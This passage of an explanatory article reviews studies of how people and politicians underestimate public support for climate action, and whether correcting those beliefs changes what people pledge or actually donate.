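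The true figure is uncertain. Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, asked Germans in an online panel the same question, and the share who said yes was about 27 percentage points lower than in Gallup's German sample. Some people may be reluctant to say no to an interviewer, though in the United States telephone and online surveys gave similar answers.

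Sevincer and colleagues also wrote to more than 6,000 German politicians. The 1,599 politicians or staff members who replied underestimated the public's willingness by 29 points, even compared with the lower online figure. Oxford's Environmental Change Institute reports that 191 delegates at the United Nations Environment Assembly guessed that 37% of people worldwide would give the 1%. Such mistakes may matter more than the public's, because a politician who expects voters to resist a climate law may not propose it. The law would bind everyone, so voters would not have to rely on one another's goodwill.

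### Does correcting beliefs change behaviour?

In a US experiment, Andre, Boneva and colleagues, who also ran the global survey, corrected people's beliefs about how many Americans act or think they should act against climate change. This raised their willingness to act and their support for climate policies, most of all among climate sceptics. In one part of the experiment, The Nation (2025) reports, participants had guessed that 61% of people thought citizens should try to fight the climate crisis, when the true figure was 79%. Those who learned this before dividing a sum of money with a charity gave $16 more on average.

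Later tests have been less encouraging. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026), in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, surveyed 2,801 Germans around the 2021 election and questioned 2,019 of them again about two weeks later. Half of the original sample saw a page of real poll results, for example that 84% thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate. In the second survey, they still gave higher estimates of public support, but the effects on their own views and intended behavior were small, short-lived and mostly not significant.

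Germans already strongly supported climate action, which left little room for improvement. But Sandra Geiger and colleagues also found that information about the real consensus was largely ineffective in eleven countries. The Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* reports that people in all eleven had underestimated how many others believe in human-caused climate change, with gaps ranging from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

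Intentions cost nothing, so Kevin Tiede, Katharina Maur and Cornelia Betsch also measured what people did. Their five experiments in Germany and the United States had 5,081 participants, according to their preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*. In one, participants said whether they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, and then had the chance to do it. They also guessed how others had responded. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, gives the results:

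| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Said they would donate** | 37% | 34% |
| **Did donate** | 4% | 23% |

Participants slightly underestimated how many people would promise to donate, but thought that almost six times as many had donated as really had. Pessimism about other people's donations therefore cannot explain why donations were so low. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede says he thinks the pattern arises partly because people generally guess towards the middle, so they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities.

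In two further experiments, the researchers told some participants that 68% of people were willing to contribute and others that only 4% had donated. The 68% figure made people more likely to say they would donate, but neither figure had an obvious effect on actual donations. So few people donated that experiments of this size could miss a small effect. Tiede also acknowledges that people might give more if they had longer to decide and could choose the charity.

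The result may differ from the American one because people were making different decisions. Someone dividing a sum from the researchers can easily move a few dollars towards the charity, while 1% of household income is a larger amount and comes from the person's own money. The two teams also corrected different beliefs, since Andre and colleagues told people what others thought was right and Tiede's team told them what others said they would do or had done.

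At most about one in nine of the people who said they would donate did so, assuming every donor had first promised to. As in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, people saved money by breaking the promise whatever anyone else did, so hearing that many people have promised gives little assurance that they will donate. Tiede, Maur and Betsch recommend making climate-friendly behaviour cheaper and more convenient, which would change the payoffs as well as what people expect of one another.
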